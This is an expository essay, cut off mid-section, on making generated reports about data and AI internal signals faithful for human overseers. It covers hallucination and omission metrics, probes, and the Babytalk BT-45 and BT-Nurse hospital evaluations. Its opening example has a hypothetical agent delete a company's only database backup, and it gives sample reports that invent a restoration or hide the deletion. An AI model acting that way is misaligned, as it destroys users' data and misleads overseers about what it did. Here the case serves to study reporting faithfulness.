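# Turning Internal Model Signals into Faithful Plain-Language Reports

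## From internal signals to sentences: the problem and its terms

Data-to-text generation turns non-language data, such as sensor readings, database records or match statistics, into ordinary sentences. Programs that do this have written weather forecasts for practical use since the early 1990s, and they also write election stories, financial summaries and notes for hospital staff. People who oversee AI systems now need something similar. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and a software agent (a program that carries out a many-step task by itself) can leave a log far too long to check by eye. The overseer, the person who must judge or act on such a system, often has to rely on sentences that another program wrote about it.

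Suppose an agent has the job of freeing up space on a company's server. Its log holds six facts:

1. The run started at 09:00.
2. The agent deleted 40 temporary files.
3. It compressed 12 old videos.
4. It deleted the only backup of the customer database.
5. Disk use fell from 91% to 60%.
6. The run ended at 09:07.

The overseer has to decide whether to approve the clean-up or undo parts of it. The two clock times make no difference to that decision, but the other four facts do. She might receive any of these texts:

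- **Report A:** "The agent deleted 40 temporary files and the only backup of the customer database. It compressed 12 old videos. Disk use fell from 91% to 60%."
- **Report B:** the same text as A, plus "It restored the backup before the run ended."
- **Report C:** "The agent deleted 40 temporary files and compressed 12 old videos. Disk use fell from 91% to 60%."
- **Report D:** "The agent deleted 40 temporary files and a backup of the customer database. It compressed 12 old videos. Disk use fell from 91% to 60%."

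The log is the signal, the non-linguistic input that a report describes. The report is the text written from it for a person to read, and a claim is one checkable statement in the report. Report A is faithful because its claims are true of the signal and it includes everything its reader needs from the signal. Report B contains an unsupported claim, which most researchers call a hallucination and some call a confabulation. The signal does not support the claim because the log lists every step and does not include a restoration. Report C has an omission, a fact in the signal that the reader needed but the report left out. Report D is true but misleading, because most people who read "a backup" will assume that there are others.

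All four texts read equally well to someone who has never seen the log. A report is plausible if its readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for explanations of AI models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also warned against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users succeed. Suppose a tool highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task without learning anything about how the model reached its answers.

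### Precision and recall

Two fractions capture most of what went wrong in the example:

precision = claims that are true of the signal ÷ all claims in the report

recall = needed facts that the report mentions ÷ all needed facts

| Report | True claims | Precision | Needed facts mentioned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
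| C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

Report D gets full marks if the person counting accepts "a backup" as a mention of fact 4. A stricter counter would require "the only backup" and put recall at 0.75. The scores also give every fact equal weight. If report C had left out the compressed videos instead of the deleted backup, its recall would still be 0.75, but the omission would be nearly harmless. Ehud Reiter (2025) makes the same point about summaries of medical consultations in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*. A summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them cause harm.

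Recall is harder to measure than precision. A checker can measure precision by looking up each claim in the log, but to measure recall, someone must first list what the report should have contained, which depends on the reader's task. An engineer who wants to schedule the clean-up every night needs the start time, the end time and the space gained. Measured against those three items, the same text of report A has a recall of one third.

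Automatic scoring often avoids the problem by counting every fact in the source as needed. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes a method that extracts facts from the source and output as triples of subject, predicate and object, compares the two sets, and combines precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score, F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). Under this method, report A recalls only four of six facts, and a report would have to include the whole log to score 1. F1 also doesn't distinguish between types of error. Using the recall figures in the table, report B scores 0.89 and report C scores 0.86, though B contains an invented rescue and C omits the deletion.

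Some tasks come with a list of the facts a text must include. If a program must express every slot (every field, such as price or location) of a short restaurant record, a checker can count the missing and wrong ones, as the slot error rate does. Most signals are too large for this. Van Deemter and Reiter, in *“Lying” in computer-generated texts*, think some omissions are inevitable, because a text short enough to read cannot include everything that might be relevant, and because a program that summarises patient data does not, and arguably cannot, identify what a doctor will find most relevant. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions*, calls omissions in medical texts extremely important and harder to detect than hallucinations, and suspects that this difficulty is partly why researchers largely ignore them.

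### What counts as a hallucination

Precision is harder to assess than it looks because researchers disagree on what counts as an error. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, applied three published schemes to the same few sentences. The input was a record with three slots, which stated that x is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low. Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner define hallucination as output that does not follow from the input, and omission as input that does not follow from the output. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The third scheme sorts errors mainly by the kind of word that is wrong, such as a number or a name. The table compares the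 first two schemes with van Deemter's own proposal.

| Sentence | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | omission | no category | too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | independent |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | contradictory |

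Dušek and Kasner's scheme does not distinguish the last two rows, and Ji's does not distinguish the middle two, although the rows in each pair pose different risks to a reader. Van Deemter's repair uses logical consequence, written ⊨. If input ⊨ output and output ⊨ input, the two match. If only the first holds, the output is too weak; if only the second holds, it is too strong. If neither holds, the output contradicts the input when input ⊨ ¬output, and otherwise the two are independent.

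He acknowledges three limits. The scheme puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant", because both are logically independent of the record. Vague words are also a problem, since it is unclear whether a temperature above 22°C implies that the day is warm. And the scheme fits in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. This last limit is serious in the server example. Reports A, C and D all follow from the log but none implies the whole of it, so the scheme classes all three as "too weak", even though one is faithful and the other two could lead the company to lose its data.

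They differ in what the reader infers, and here van Deemter borrows from logical work on lying. A text withholds information if something is true, the text does not convey it, and the reader believes the text would have conveyed it if it were true. For example, people who hear a forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane conclude that none is coming. Report C misleads the overseer in this way. A half-truth is a true statement from which the reader draws a false conclusion, as with "a backup" in report D. Reiter would go further and count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

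That seems right for an overseer, who acts on what she comes to believe. But it makes counting harder, because two annotators can disagree about what a reader would infer, and van Deemter expects substantial disagreement if annotators try to apply such categories to essays. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed human evaluations of hallucination and found that definitions and terminology still vary substantially. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

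### Two links, either of which can fail

The discussion so far has assumed that the log is accurate. If a faulty logging program recorded a deletion that never happened, Report A would still be faithful to the log, but the overseer would believe something false about the agent. Precision and recall, as defined above, test only the link from the signal to the report, not the link from the model to the signal.

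A sentence can describe a sensor reading accurately and still be false about what the sensor measures. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2025) describes heart-rate traces from a neonatal ward that drop to zero at several points. This happens because a sensor loses contact with the skin when a baby kicks or a nurse picks the baby up. Babytalk, the family of hospital report generators that includes BT-45, had to filter out such readings first, since a report that a baby's heart had stopped would have matched the trace but been false.

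With neural networks, the link from model to signal is much harder to check. Attention weights, for instance, are numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. Some researchers treated them as a direct view of a model's reasoning until, as Jacovi and Goldberg recount, later studies cast doubt on that. The sentence "The model relied mainly on the word *refund*" may therefore report the weights accurately and still be wrong about the model. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

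The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because different fields use it differently. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, usually call an explanation faithful when it reflects the model's actual reasoning. This combines two questions, whether the signal reflects the model and whether the report reflects the signal. In data-to-text work, a text is faithful when it reflects the input data. Using "faithful" only for the relation between report and signal, and asking separately whether the signal reflects the model, is clearer. Under any of these definitions, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation and so loses information, and that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

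### Template pipelines and learned explainers

A template pipeline generates text by using hand-written rules to choose content and wording. The simplest template is a sentence with gaps. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) gives the example "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute", which a program completes from a match database. Larger systems process the data in several stages, which Reiter illustrates with a simplified driving log that records a car's speed every second on two streets with a 30 mph limit. Signal analysis finds three stretches of speeding, two on King Street and one on St Machar Drive, and discards a single slower reading in the middle of one stretch as GPS noise. Data interpretation groups the two King Street incidents. Document planning then performs content selection, the decision about which facts to mention,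 and keeps the King Street group but drops the other incident. The last two stages choose the words and the grammar, producing "You sped twice on King Street." The sentence is true, and anyone can find the exact rule that excluded St Machar Drive.

Weather forecasting was the early test case. *Synthesizing Weather Forecasts from Formatted Data* (Kittredge, Polguère and Goldberg, 1986) presented a program that wrote marine forecasts directly from weather data. Its successor, FoG, entered regular use in Canada in 1991–92, and *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System* (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994) reported that it produced 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts. FoG's designers left out rare kinds of sentence that needed deep meteorological reasoning, such as warnings of higher winds in Arctic fjords, because the rules would have cost too much to write. Over time they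 came under pressure to include such information because it mattered for safety at sea. Because this kind of omission is built into the program, it recurs in every forecast until someone writes the missing rule.

A learned explainer is a generator whose choice of content and wording comes from training. Developers show a neural network many pairs of data and human-written text, and it learns to produce the text from the data in a single step. This approach spread from about 2015, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many researchers began giving the data to a general language model with an instruction to describe it. The network's output still depends on choices about what to mention and how to word it, but no one can point to the rule behind them. Its typical errors also have a different source, the patterns in its training text. Van Deemter and Reiter explain that if "coughing" is often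 followed by "and sneezing" in that text, the network may report that a patient who only coughs is also sneezing. Training on human-written explanations adds a further danger when the generator has to explain another model's decision. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this favours plausibility without guaranteeing faithfulness.

Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, summarize the usual contrast: rule-based texts are generally correct but sometimes clumsy, while neural texts are fluent but sometimes wrong. These are tendencies, because rules have bugs and can mishandle noisy data. The clumsy text may be safer for an overseer, who is more likely to believe a well-written falsehood. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a way to combine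 the two approaches, in which a language model writes the rules as short Python programs and those programs generate the text. The system matched human reference texts less closely than a fully trained neural generator did, but it hallucinated significantly less.

### Activations and probes

To write rules, a person has to know what the input means. Whoever wrote the driving rules knew which column held the speed, but the values in a language model's internal state have no labels.

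A language model splits its input into pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands long, and the model computes the next layer's lists from these. Each list is called an activation. It contains the information the model has computed so far and will use later, perhaps that the text is French or that a sentence is a question. This information is usually spread over many of the numbers, so a person can learn very little by reading them one by one.

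A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property directly from activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects activations from texts whose language is known and fits a set of weights that separates the French cases from the rest. Suppose a toy activation is (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and the fitted weights are (1.0, −2.0, 0.5). Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.35 = 2.55. If the fitted threshold is 1, the probe classifies the text as French, and a template can turn that result into a sentence. The result has a known meaning, and the researcher can measure its error rate on texts held back from the fitting. But a probe covers only the property it was built to detect, and finding information in an activation does not establish that the model uses it.

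To find properties that nobody thought to ask about, researchers train a verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation into free text. They no longer have to choose a question in advance, but they also have no list of correct answers, so they cannot look up each claim or count what the text leaves out. Natural language autoencoders instead test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any such check must be able to refute the explanation. Some earlier explanation methods failed this requirement because their output stayed the same after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

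## Summaries of intensive-care data for doctors and nurses

BT-45 is a template pipeline that turns about 45 minutes of data on a newborn baby in intensive care into a few short paragraphs of English. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen built it for the Babytalk project, working with doctors and nurses at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Every number in its input has a known meaning, so anyone who doubts a sentence can look up the readings behind it. The project also tested whether staff chose better actions after reading the reports. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues knew of no earlier data-to-text system tested this way (*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*).

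Neonatal units usually show these data as line graphs on a single screen. The graphs are hard to read quickly, partly because they contain many artefacts (false readings, such as those from a loose sensor). Experienced staff learn to recognise artefacts, but a junior doctor or nurse may struggle to tell which changes in the graphs reflect the baby's condition. A written summary could leave out the false readings and give staff less to keep in mind.

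Law and colleagues (2005) tested text summaries written by people. *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment, in which 40 neonatal doctors and nurses saw data from former patients, half of the scenarios as graphs and half as text, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. Two experts had written the texts without any medical interpretation, so readers still had to work out what to do. The doctors and nurses chose more of the appropriate actions after reading text than after looking at graphs. But some of the texts had taken several hours to write, which was too long for use on a ward. The Babytalk team wanted BT-45 to provide the same benefit automatically.

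### From sensor readings to text

Reiter and colleagues illustrate the program with a scenario for which, they note, it produced relatively poor text. The scenario covers one baby from 13:30 to 14:10. Seven channels recorded heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation (how fully the blood is loaded with oxygen), oxygen and carbon dioxide levels measured through the skin, and the temperatures of the chest and a toe. At one reading per second, they produced about 16,800 numbers. Staff also logged a blood transfusion at 13:35, crying at 13:38, two changes to the oxygen supply, one change to the incubator temperature, and three attempts to insert a line (a thin tube) into a vein.

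BT-45 begins with signal analysis, which looks for patterns such as spikes and trends in the raw numbers and tries to identify artefacts. In this scenario, the oxygen level measured through the skin rose at one point to about 19 kilopascals. That is improbably high for a baby's blood, and BT-45 correctly classed it as an artefact.

Data abstraction then groups small events into larger ones. The log recorded three insertions and three removals of the line between 13:53 and 14:09. BT-45 replaced these entries with a single event, a failed attempt to insert a line. To do this, it used an ontology, a structured list of medical concepts and the relations between them. This stage also infers causes. BT-45 linked a fall in oxygen saturation at 13:50 to the decision a minute later to give the baby more oxygen.

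The next stage, document planning, selects the content. Rules based on clinicians' advice estimate the medical importance of each event, and the program builds the text from the most important events and others connected with them. In this example, it dropped most of the spikes in oxygen and carbon dioxide. Finally, in microplanning and realisation, BT-45 chooses the words, tenses and grammar. The grouped event became a statement that three attempts to insert a line had failed at 13:53, the time the first attempt began.

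The experts' text for the same 40 minutes differs in several places.

| | BT-45's text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | stayed at about 151 | rose steadily from 140 to 165 |
| Oxygen level through the skin | two sudden falls and one spike, to 14.8 | repeated spikes, up to 19.2 |
| Oxygen saturation readings | no mention of artefacts | several episodes of artefact |
| Chest temperature | fell to 36.2°C, with a spike to 40.5°C | rose sharply to 40°C, then dropped to 28.5°C |
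| Inserting the line | three failed attempts at 13:53 | several attempts between 13:50 and 14:10 |
| Crying | not mentioned | mentioned |

The two descriptions of the heart rate come from the same trace. An average of about 151 is consistent with a steady rise from 140 to 165, but a reader of BT-45's text would believe nothing had changed. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that the program often had trouble finding a slow trend among short spikes. BT-45's text also becomes hard to follow near the end. After describing the failed attempts, it lists five sudden changes in the readings, then returns to an earlier reduction in the oxygen supply and ends with a previous examination of the baby.

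### Decisions with graphs, human text and BT-45

Van der Meulen and colleagues tested BT-45 with 35 doctors and nurses from the Edinburgh unit. The researchers prepared 24 scenarios from the records of past patients and made three versions of each: graphs, BT-45's text, and a text that a consultant and two experienced nurses had agreed on. Each participant saw every scenario once, with eight in each format, and had up to three minutes per scenario to tick any of 18 actions, including doing nothing. The researchers did not tell participants that a computer had written some of the texts. Nobody seemed to realise it, though several people found some of BT-45's descriptions awkward or inconsistent.

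The three clinicians who wrote the human texts also sorted the 18 actions for each scenario into appropriate, inappropriate (possibly harmful) and neutral ones. The score for a scenario was:

score = appropriate actions chosen ÷ all appropriate actions − inappropriate actions chosen ÷ all inappropriate actions

The score ranges from −1 to 1. In the scenario above, the clinicians considered four actions appropriate: adjusting the monitoring equipment, comforting the baby, managing the temperature and analysing a blood sample. Two were neutral and the other 12 were inappropriate. Suppose a nurse chose two appropriate actions, adjusting the equipment and managing the temperature, and one inappropriate action, ordering an X-ray. Her score would be 2/4 − 1/12 = 0.42. Choosing every action would score 0.

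Under this rule, choosing an inappropriate action lowers the score only a little when the list contains many of them. The nurse would lose 0.08 for choosing the X-ray and 0.25 for each appropriate action she missed. She would lose no more for an unnecessary blood transfusion than for the X-ray. The scores therefore mainly measure whether staff found the right actions, and only weakly reflect how much harm their mistakes might have done.

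Staff scored 0.39 on average with the human texts, 0.34 with BT-45's texts and 0.33 with graphs. The overall difference between the three formats just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). In separate tests, staff scored significantly higher with the human texts than with either the graphs or BT-45's texts (both p < 0.05), while scores with BT-45's texts and the graphs did not differ significantly. An analysis that treated scenarios rather than people as the units showed the same pattern, with a clearer overall effect (p < 0.005). Speed did not differ significantly between formats. People who began with an appropriate action took an average of 73 seconds to choose it with graphs, 77 with human texts and 79 with BT-45's texts.

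Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that BT-45's texts were at least as good as the graphs. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a test with 35 people whose scores varied widely could easily miss a modest difference in either direction. A tie is still a respectable result for BT-45, since staff used similar graphs every day and had never worked with its texts.

The researchers also scored the choices on two measures that correspond to recall and precision, for actions instead of claims. The share of appropriate actions that staff chose was again highest with the human texts. The share of chosen actions that were appropriate did not differ significantly between formats. So the human texts seem to have helped staff notice more of what the baby needed, without making any given choice more likely to be right.

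The averages for each staff group were:

| Staff group | Graphs | Human text | BT-45's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses (8) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses (9) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors (9) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors (9) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Junior staff had a year or less of experience in their speciality, and senior staff had eight years or more. The effect of format did not differ significantly between groups, so these figures are only suggestive. Van der Meulen and colleagues thought that both groups of doctors seemed to do somewhat better with BT-45's text than with graphs. In their figures, this was true of the junior doctors but not the senior ones, who scored 0.33 with BT-45's text and 0.36 with graphs. The junior nurses gained most from human text and scored lowest with BT-45's, which weighs against the hope that generated summaries would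 especially help inexperienced staff.

The test disadvantaged BT-45 in two ways that the averages don't show. The clinicians who wrote the human texts also decided which actions were appropriate, so even without interpreting the data, they may have described the facts that pointed towards those actions. The graphs also benefited from the clinicians' choices, because the markers below them showed only the logged events that the human texts mentioned, whereas BT-45 had to select events itself.

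### What the importance rules left out

Each scenario led up to one main action, or to none. Reiter and colleagues compared average scores for each main action and found that BT-45's scores varied widely.

| Main action | Human text | BT-45's text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
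| Adjust the air pressure supporting the airways (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 did significantly worse than the human writers in the scenarios about equipment, temperature and no action. These account for its whole shortfall, since across the other five types of scenario its texts averaged 0.34 and the human texts 0.30. The equipment scenarios alone make up about three fifths of the overall gap. There were only three scenarios for each main action, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they also found a plausible cause in the texts for each of the three weaknesses.

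The importance rules worked poorly in the equipment scenarios because they gave low importance to events that BT-45 classed as artefacts. This is sensible when a baby needs treatment, since a doctor deciding whether to support the blood pressure does not want a list of slipped sensors. But when the right response is to fix a sensor, she needs to know which readings are false. In the example scenario, the main action was to adjust the equipment, and the oxygen and carbon dioxide traces were full of artefacts. BT-45's text mentioned one spike in the oxygen level and did not identify any reading as false. The human writers generally left out artefacts too, but here they described the spikes and stated that the saturation readings contained artefacts.

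This is hard to fix by adjusting importance scores. If the rules scored every artefact highly, BT-45 would fill other reports with irrelevant artefacts. Reiter and colleagues considered having the program first decide whether staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, and then choose the content accordingly. They were unsure whether this was desirable or feasible. This step would turn a program that describes data into one that diagnoses, and if the diagnosis was wrong, the report might leave out the facts that would have shown the reader the mistake.

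Leaving out artefacts also made some passages confusing. BT-45 reported that the baby's oxygen level had suddenly decreased to 8.1 and, two sentences later, that it had suddenly decreased to 9.3. Participants complained that this made no sense, since a value cannot fall from 8.1 to 9.3. Both decreases were in the trace, but the reading had risen to about 19 between them. BT-45 had left out the rise because it was an artefact, which was a medically correct reason. Briefly mentioning the false high reading would have prevented the confusion and told readers that the sensor needed attention.

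Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of continuity, by analogy with film-making, where scenes shot at different times have to fit together. In the human text for the same scenario, the toe temperature similarly falls to 35.4°C and later "falls" to 35.7°C, yet no participant complained about continuity in the human texts. The researchers suggest that a gap may be more noticeable when the two statements are close together in the text and the events are close together in time.

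Staff also did worse with BT-45 when the right decision was to leave the baby alone. They needed to know that the baby had been stable for the whole period, but BT-45 was better at describing events than at summarising long stretches without any. In one of the temperature scenarios, it gave the chest temperature as 36.4°C and the toe temperature as 34.0°C, and reported in a separate paragraph that the toe temperature had decreased to 33.4°C over 44 minutes. The human writers said in one sentence that the baby was warm centrally but the toe temperature drifted down. The facts are nearly the same, but "warm" is also a judgement about whether the chest temperature is good or bad, which readers of BT-45's text had to make themselves.

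The same example shows why BT-45 did badly on the temperature scenarios. Doctors and nurses read the two temperatures together because the contrast between them matters. BT-45 mostly described each channel separately and gave lower priority to grouping related ones. Across all 24 scenarios, 18 paragraphs in its texts mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts. Temperature also changes slowly, and BT-45's signal analysis was better at finding patterns that lasted seconds than patterns that lasted minutes.

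Careless wording could also mislead readers even when the data were correct. BT-45 gave a grouped event the time at which it began, which does little harm when three attempts all fail. But if the attempt at 14:08 had succeeded, BT-45 would have reported that after three attempts, at 13:53, a line was inserted successfully. Readers would have taken 13:53 as the time of insertion, when it was only the time the attempts began, and believed that the line had been in place for 15 minutes longer than it had.

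Two discourse analysts who compared some of the texts thought the main difference was narrative. The human writers linked related events into a story, while BT-45 often listed them and ended without a conclusion. Many of the clinicians on the project also valued stories about their patients and regretted that modern displays had replaced written notes. Narrative is a broad term, and the experiment did not isolate its effect, but it helps explain why the gap in the oxygen readings, the separate temperatures and the missing overviews caused trouble. In each case, readers had to make a connection that a human writer would have made for them.

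### Counting facts did not predict good decisions

Reiter and colleagues marked the events mentioned in BT-45's texts and in the human texts, and measured the overlap with MASI, which scores the agreement between two sets from 0 to 1. The average was 0.21, which they considered low. Greater overlap did not go with a smaller difference in staff scores between the two kinds of text, although one might expect it to if BT-45's weakness lay in its choice of facts.

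The writers and the program chose different content, but an average MASI score of 0.21 can mean that they shared well over a fifth of it. MASI divides the number of events in both texts by the number in either, then multiplies the result by a weight. The weight is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other and 1/3 if each has some events that the other lacks. For example, if two texts mention eight different events between them, five appear in both, and each text has at least one of its own, their score is 5/8 × 1/3 = 0.21.

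The evidence on structure is less clear. Reiter and colleagues compared features such as the number and size of paragraphs and found large differences. They write that these differences correlated with differences in staff scores, but then conclude that neither simple content measures nor simple structural ones predict how effective a text is. The conclusion would follow if they had accidentally left "not" out of the earlier sentence, but it is unclear from the paper which they meant. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, the project's longer journal article, lists poor narratives and poor reporting of time as weaknesses of BT-45, but this is a judgement about the texts rather than a correlation with decisions.

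Gatt and Portet (2009), in *Text content and task performance*, tried a measure that took the reader's task into account. They used the ontology to connect events and actions with the bodily functions they concern, such as respiration. They counted an event as relevant if it shared a function with at least one appropriate action. For each text, they added up these connections and weighted each action by how often staff performed it, using 43,889 actions that a research nurse had recorded over four months.

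Relevance did no better, having almost no correlation with staff scores for either BT-45's texts (r = −0.10) or the human texts (r = −0.09). Unexpectedly, staff tended to make worse decisions after reading BT-45 texts with more events (r = −0.47). This doesn't show that shorter reports would help, because scenarios in which more happens may be harder. Gatt and Portet concluded that the relationship between content and performance was weak at best.

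They suggested several reasons, such as differences between readers and the measure's failure to account for how a text connects its events. The measure was also too coarse, because it treated a fall in oxygen saturation to 60% and a stable oxygen saturation as the same kind of event, although only the fall calls for a response. Managing ventilation had a weight of 0.0326 and checking the monitoring equipment 0.0077, so a fact relevant to ventilation counted about four times as much as one relevant to the equipment. The measure therefore gave little weight to the kind of omission that hurt BT-45 most.

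Gatt and Portet (2010) later examined wording, structure and content together in *Textual properties and task based evaluation*. They reported that measures based on medical knowledge did correlate with some measures of performance, and argued for using more of that knowledge in evaluation. This is more encouraging than their earlier result, but it also means that a useful measure of such a report may need much of the expertise that went into writing it.

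### BT-Nurse on a working ward

Babytalk next tested BT-Nurse beside the cots. The system summarised a 12-hour nursing shift to help the outgoing nurse hand over to the incoming one. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a pipeline much like BT-45's, with extra steps for handling hospital records. The system extracted some facts from free-text notes and tried to fill gaps. For example, if nobody had recorded when staff inserted a breathing tube, it estimated the time from the baby's hourly ventilation records. The prototype covered the baby's current status and problems, but only breathing and circulation out of the ten bodily systems in a full summary.

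The Edinburgh unit used BT-Nurse for two months on live data about babies in its care. Towards the end of selected shifts, the program produced a summary in less than a minute, and a nurse responsible for the baby read it. The nurse then agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral on whether the summary was understandable, accurate and helpful. For helpfulness, outgoing nurses considered whether it would help them write their own summary, and incoming nurses whether it would help them plan care. In all, 54 nurses gave 165 sets of ratings on 148 summaries of 31 babies.

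| Statement about the summary | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

Hunter and colleagues report that the results were significant at p < 0.001 for all three statements, but this shows only that the three answers were not equally common. The percentages also count ratings rather than nurses, and many nurses rated several summaries. Outgoing nurses, who had just spent the shift with the baby, rejected the accuracy statement in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for incoming nurses, but the analysis found no significant difference between the two groups. If the difference is real, the incoming nurses, who most needed the summary, were less able to notice its mistakes.

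Unlike the BT-45 experiment, the BT-Nurse study did not compare the texts with graphs or human summaries. Nurses on the unit did not normally write detailed handover reports, and the study did not measure what they did after reading the texts. It therefore shows that most nurses found the texts acceptable during real work, which the BT-45 experiment could not show, but not that babies received better care. Hunter and colleagues thought BT-Nurse would not be ready for a trial of its effect on patients until it was about as accurate as the hospital's own records.

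The nurses could add comments, which the researchers divided into separate points. Of the 185 points about content, 109 concerned missing information and 46 concerned incorrect information. Many requests were for topics that BT-Nurse did not yet cover, such as nutrition, but even without these, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One wanted the summary to mention that a very small baby had a size 2.0 breathing tube. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it usually doesn't matter, but it did for this baby. BT-45's rule about artefacts had caused the same kind of omission.

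Most of BT-Nurse's incorrect statements came from bugs, and some from errors in the hospital's records. BT-Nurse sometimes listed a problem as current after staff had dealt with it, because the program misread a table in the database. Nurses made only 11 comments about language, all negative and most reflecting personal taste. Some objected that the summaries didn't give an overall picture or link what staff had observed to what they had done about it.

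Sambaraju, Reiter and colleagues (2011), in *What is in a text and what does it do*, examined this last complaint more closely by comparing BT-Nurse's texts with summaries that an expert nurse had written from the same kind of records. BT-Nurse reported more trends and exact values, while the nurse more often grouped events, evaluated them or indicated what had caused them. They also analysed one pair of texts in detail, using an early version of BT-Nurse. The nurse's text began with the baby breathing ordinary air and ended with him taking breaths by himself after a period on a ventilator. BT-Nurse's text began with a fall in oxygen saturation, described an event at 14:30 before one at 12:15, and did not mention the baby himself until the seventh line.

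The two texts also described the insertion of the breathing tube differently. The nurse put the sedative and muscle relaxant in brackets straight after the procedure, so that readers would understand why the baby had received them. BT-Nurse reported the procedure and the drugs separately, as if they had merely happened at about the same time. One pair of texts is not enough to tell how often this occurred, and the team later changed how the program expressed some causes. But a nurse who used the later version on the ward made a similar point, writing that the statements in her summary were accurate but gave no picture of the baby's current condition.

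Sambaraju and colleagues do not think the program should imitate the expert in every respect. Computers are good at analysing long series of numbers and nurses are good at drawing medical conclusions, so a generated summary might help most by finding trends that people overlook. During the ward test, BT-Nurse reported a change in a baby's heart rate that at least one nurse had not noticed.

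## Restaurant descriptions: counting what a sentence leaves out

The E2E NLG Challenge, a 2017 competition to generate restaurant descriptions, gave each system a record of three to eight slots. A complete text had to express every slot, so omissions were easy to count. They were harder to count for BT-45, which had to pick a few facts from thousands of readings, because nobody could list in advance exactly what its text should contain. Every entrant in the challenge worked from the same records, so the results also allow a direct comparison between template pipelines and trained generators.

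"E2E" stands for end-to-end, the usual name for generators that learn the whole step from data to text. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, report that 17 institutions submitted 62 systems. The organisers collected 51,426 texts from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. These texts described 6,039 different records, about eight texts to a record, and the organisers held back 630 of the records for the test. One record in the collection has six slots:

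| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| name | Green Man |
| food | French |
| price range | more than £30 |
| area | city centre |
| family friendly | no |
| near | All Bar One |

### Two ways to write the sentence

*E2E NLG Challenge* (Puzikov and Gurevych, 2018) describes a template system that took a few hours to build. Its main template begins "[name] is a [familyFriendly] [eatType] which serves [food] food" and goes on to the price, customer rating, area and nearest landmark. Each part belongs to one slot, and rules delete the parts whose slots are missing from the record. For the Green Man, they delete the parts for venue type and customer rating. Other rules fix awkward wording, such as changing "a 3 out of 5 customer rating" to "a customer rating of 3 out of 5". The program can omit a slot that is in the record only if its developers forgot to write the rule for it.

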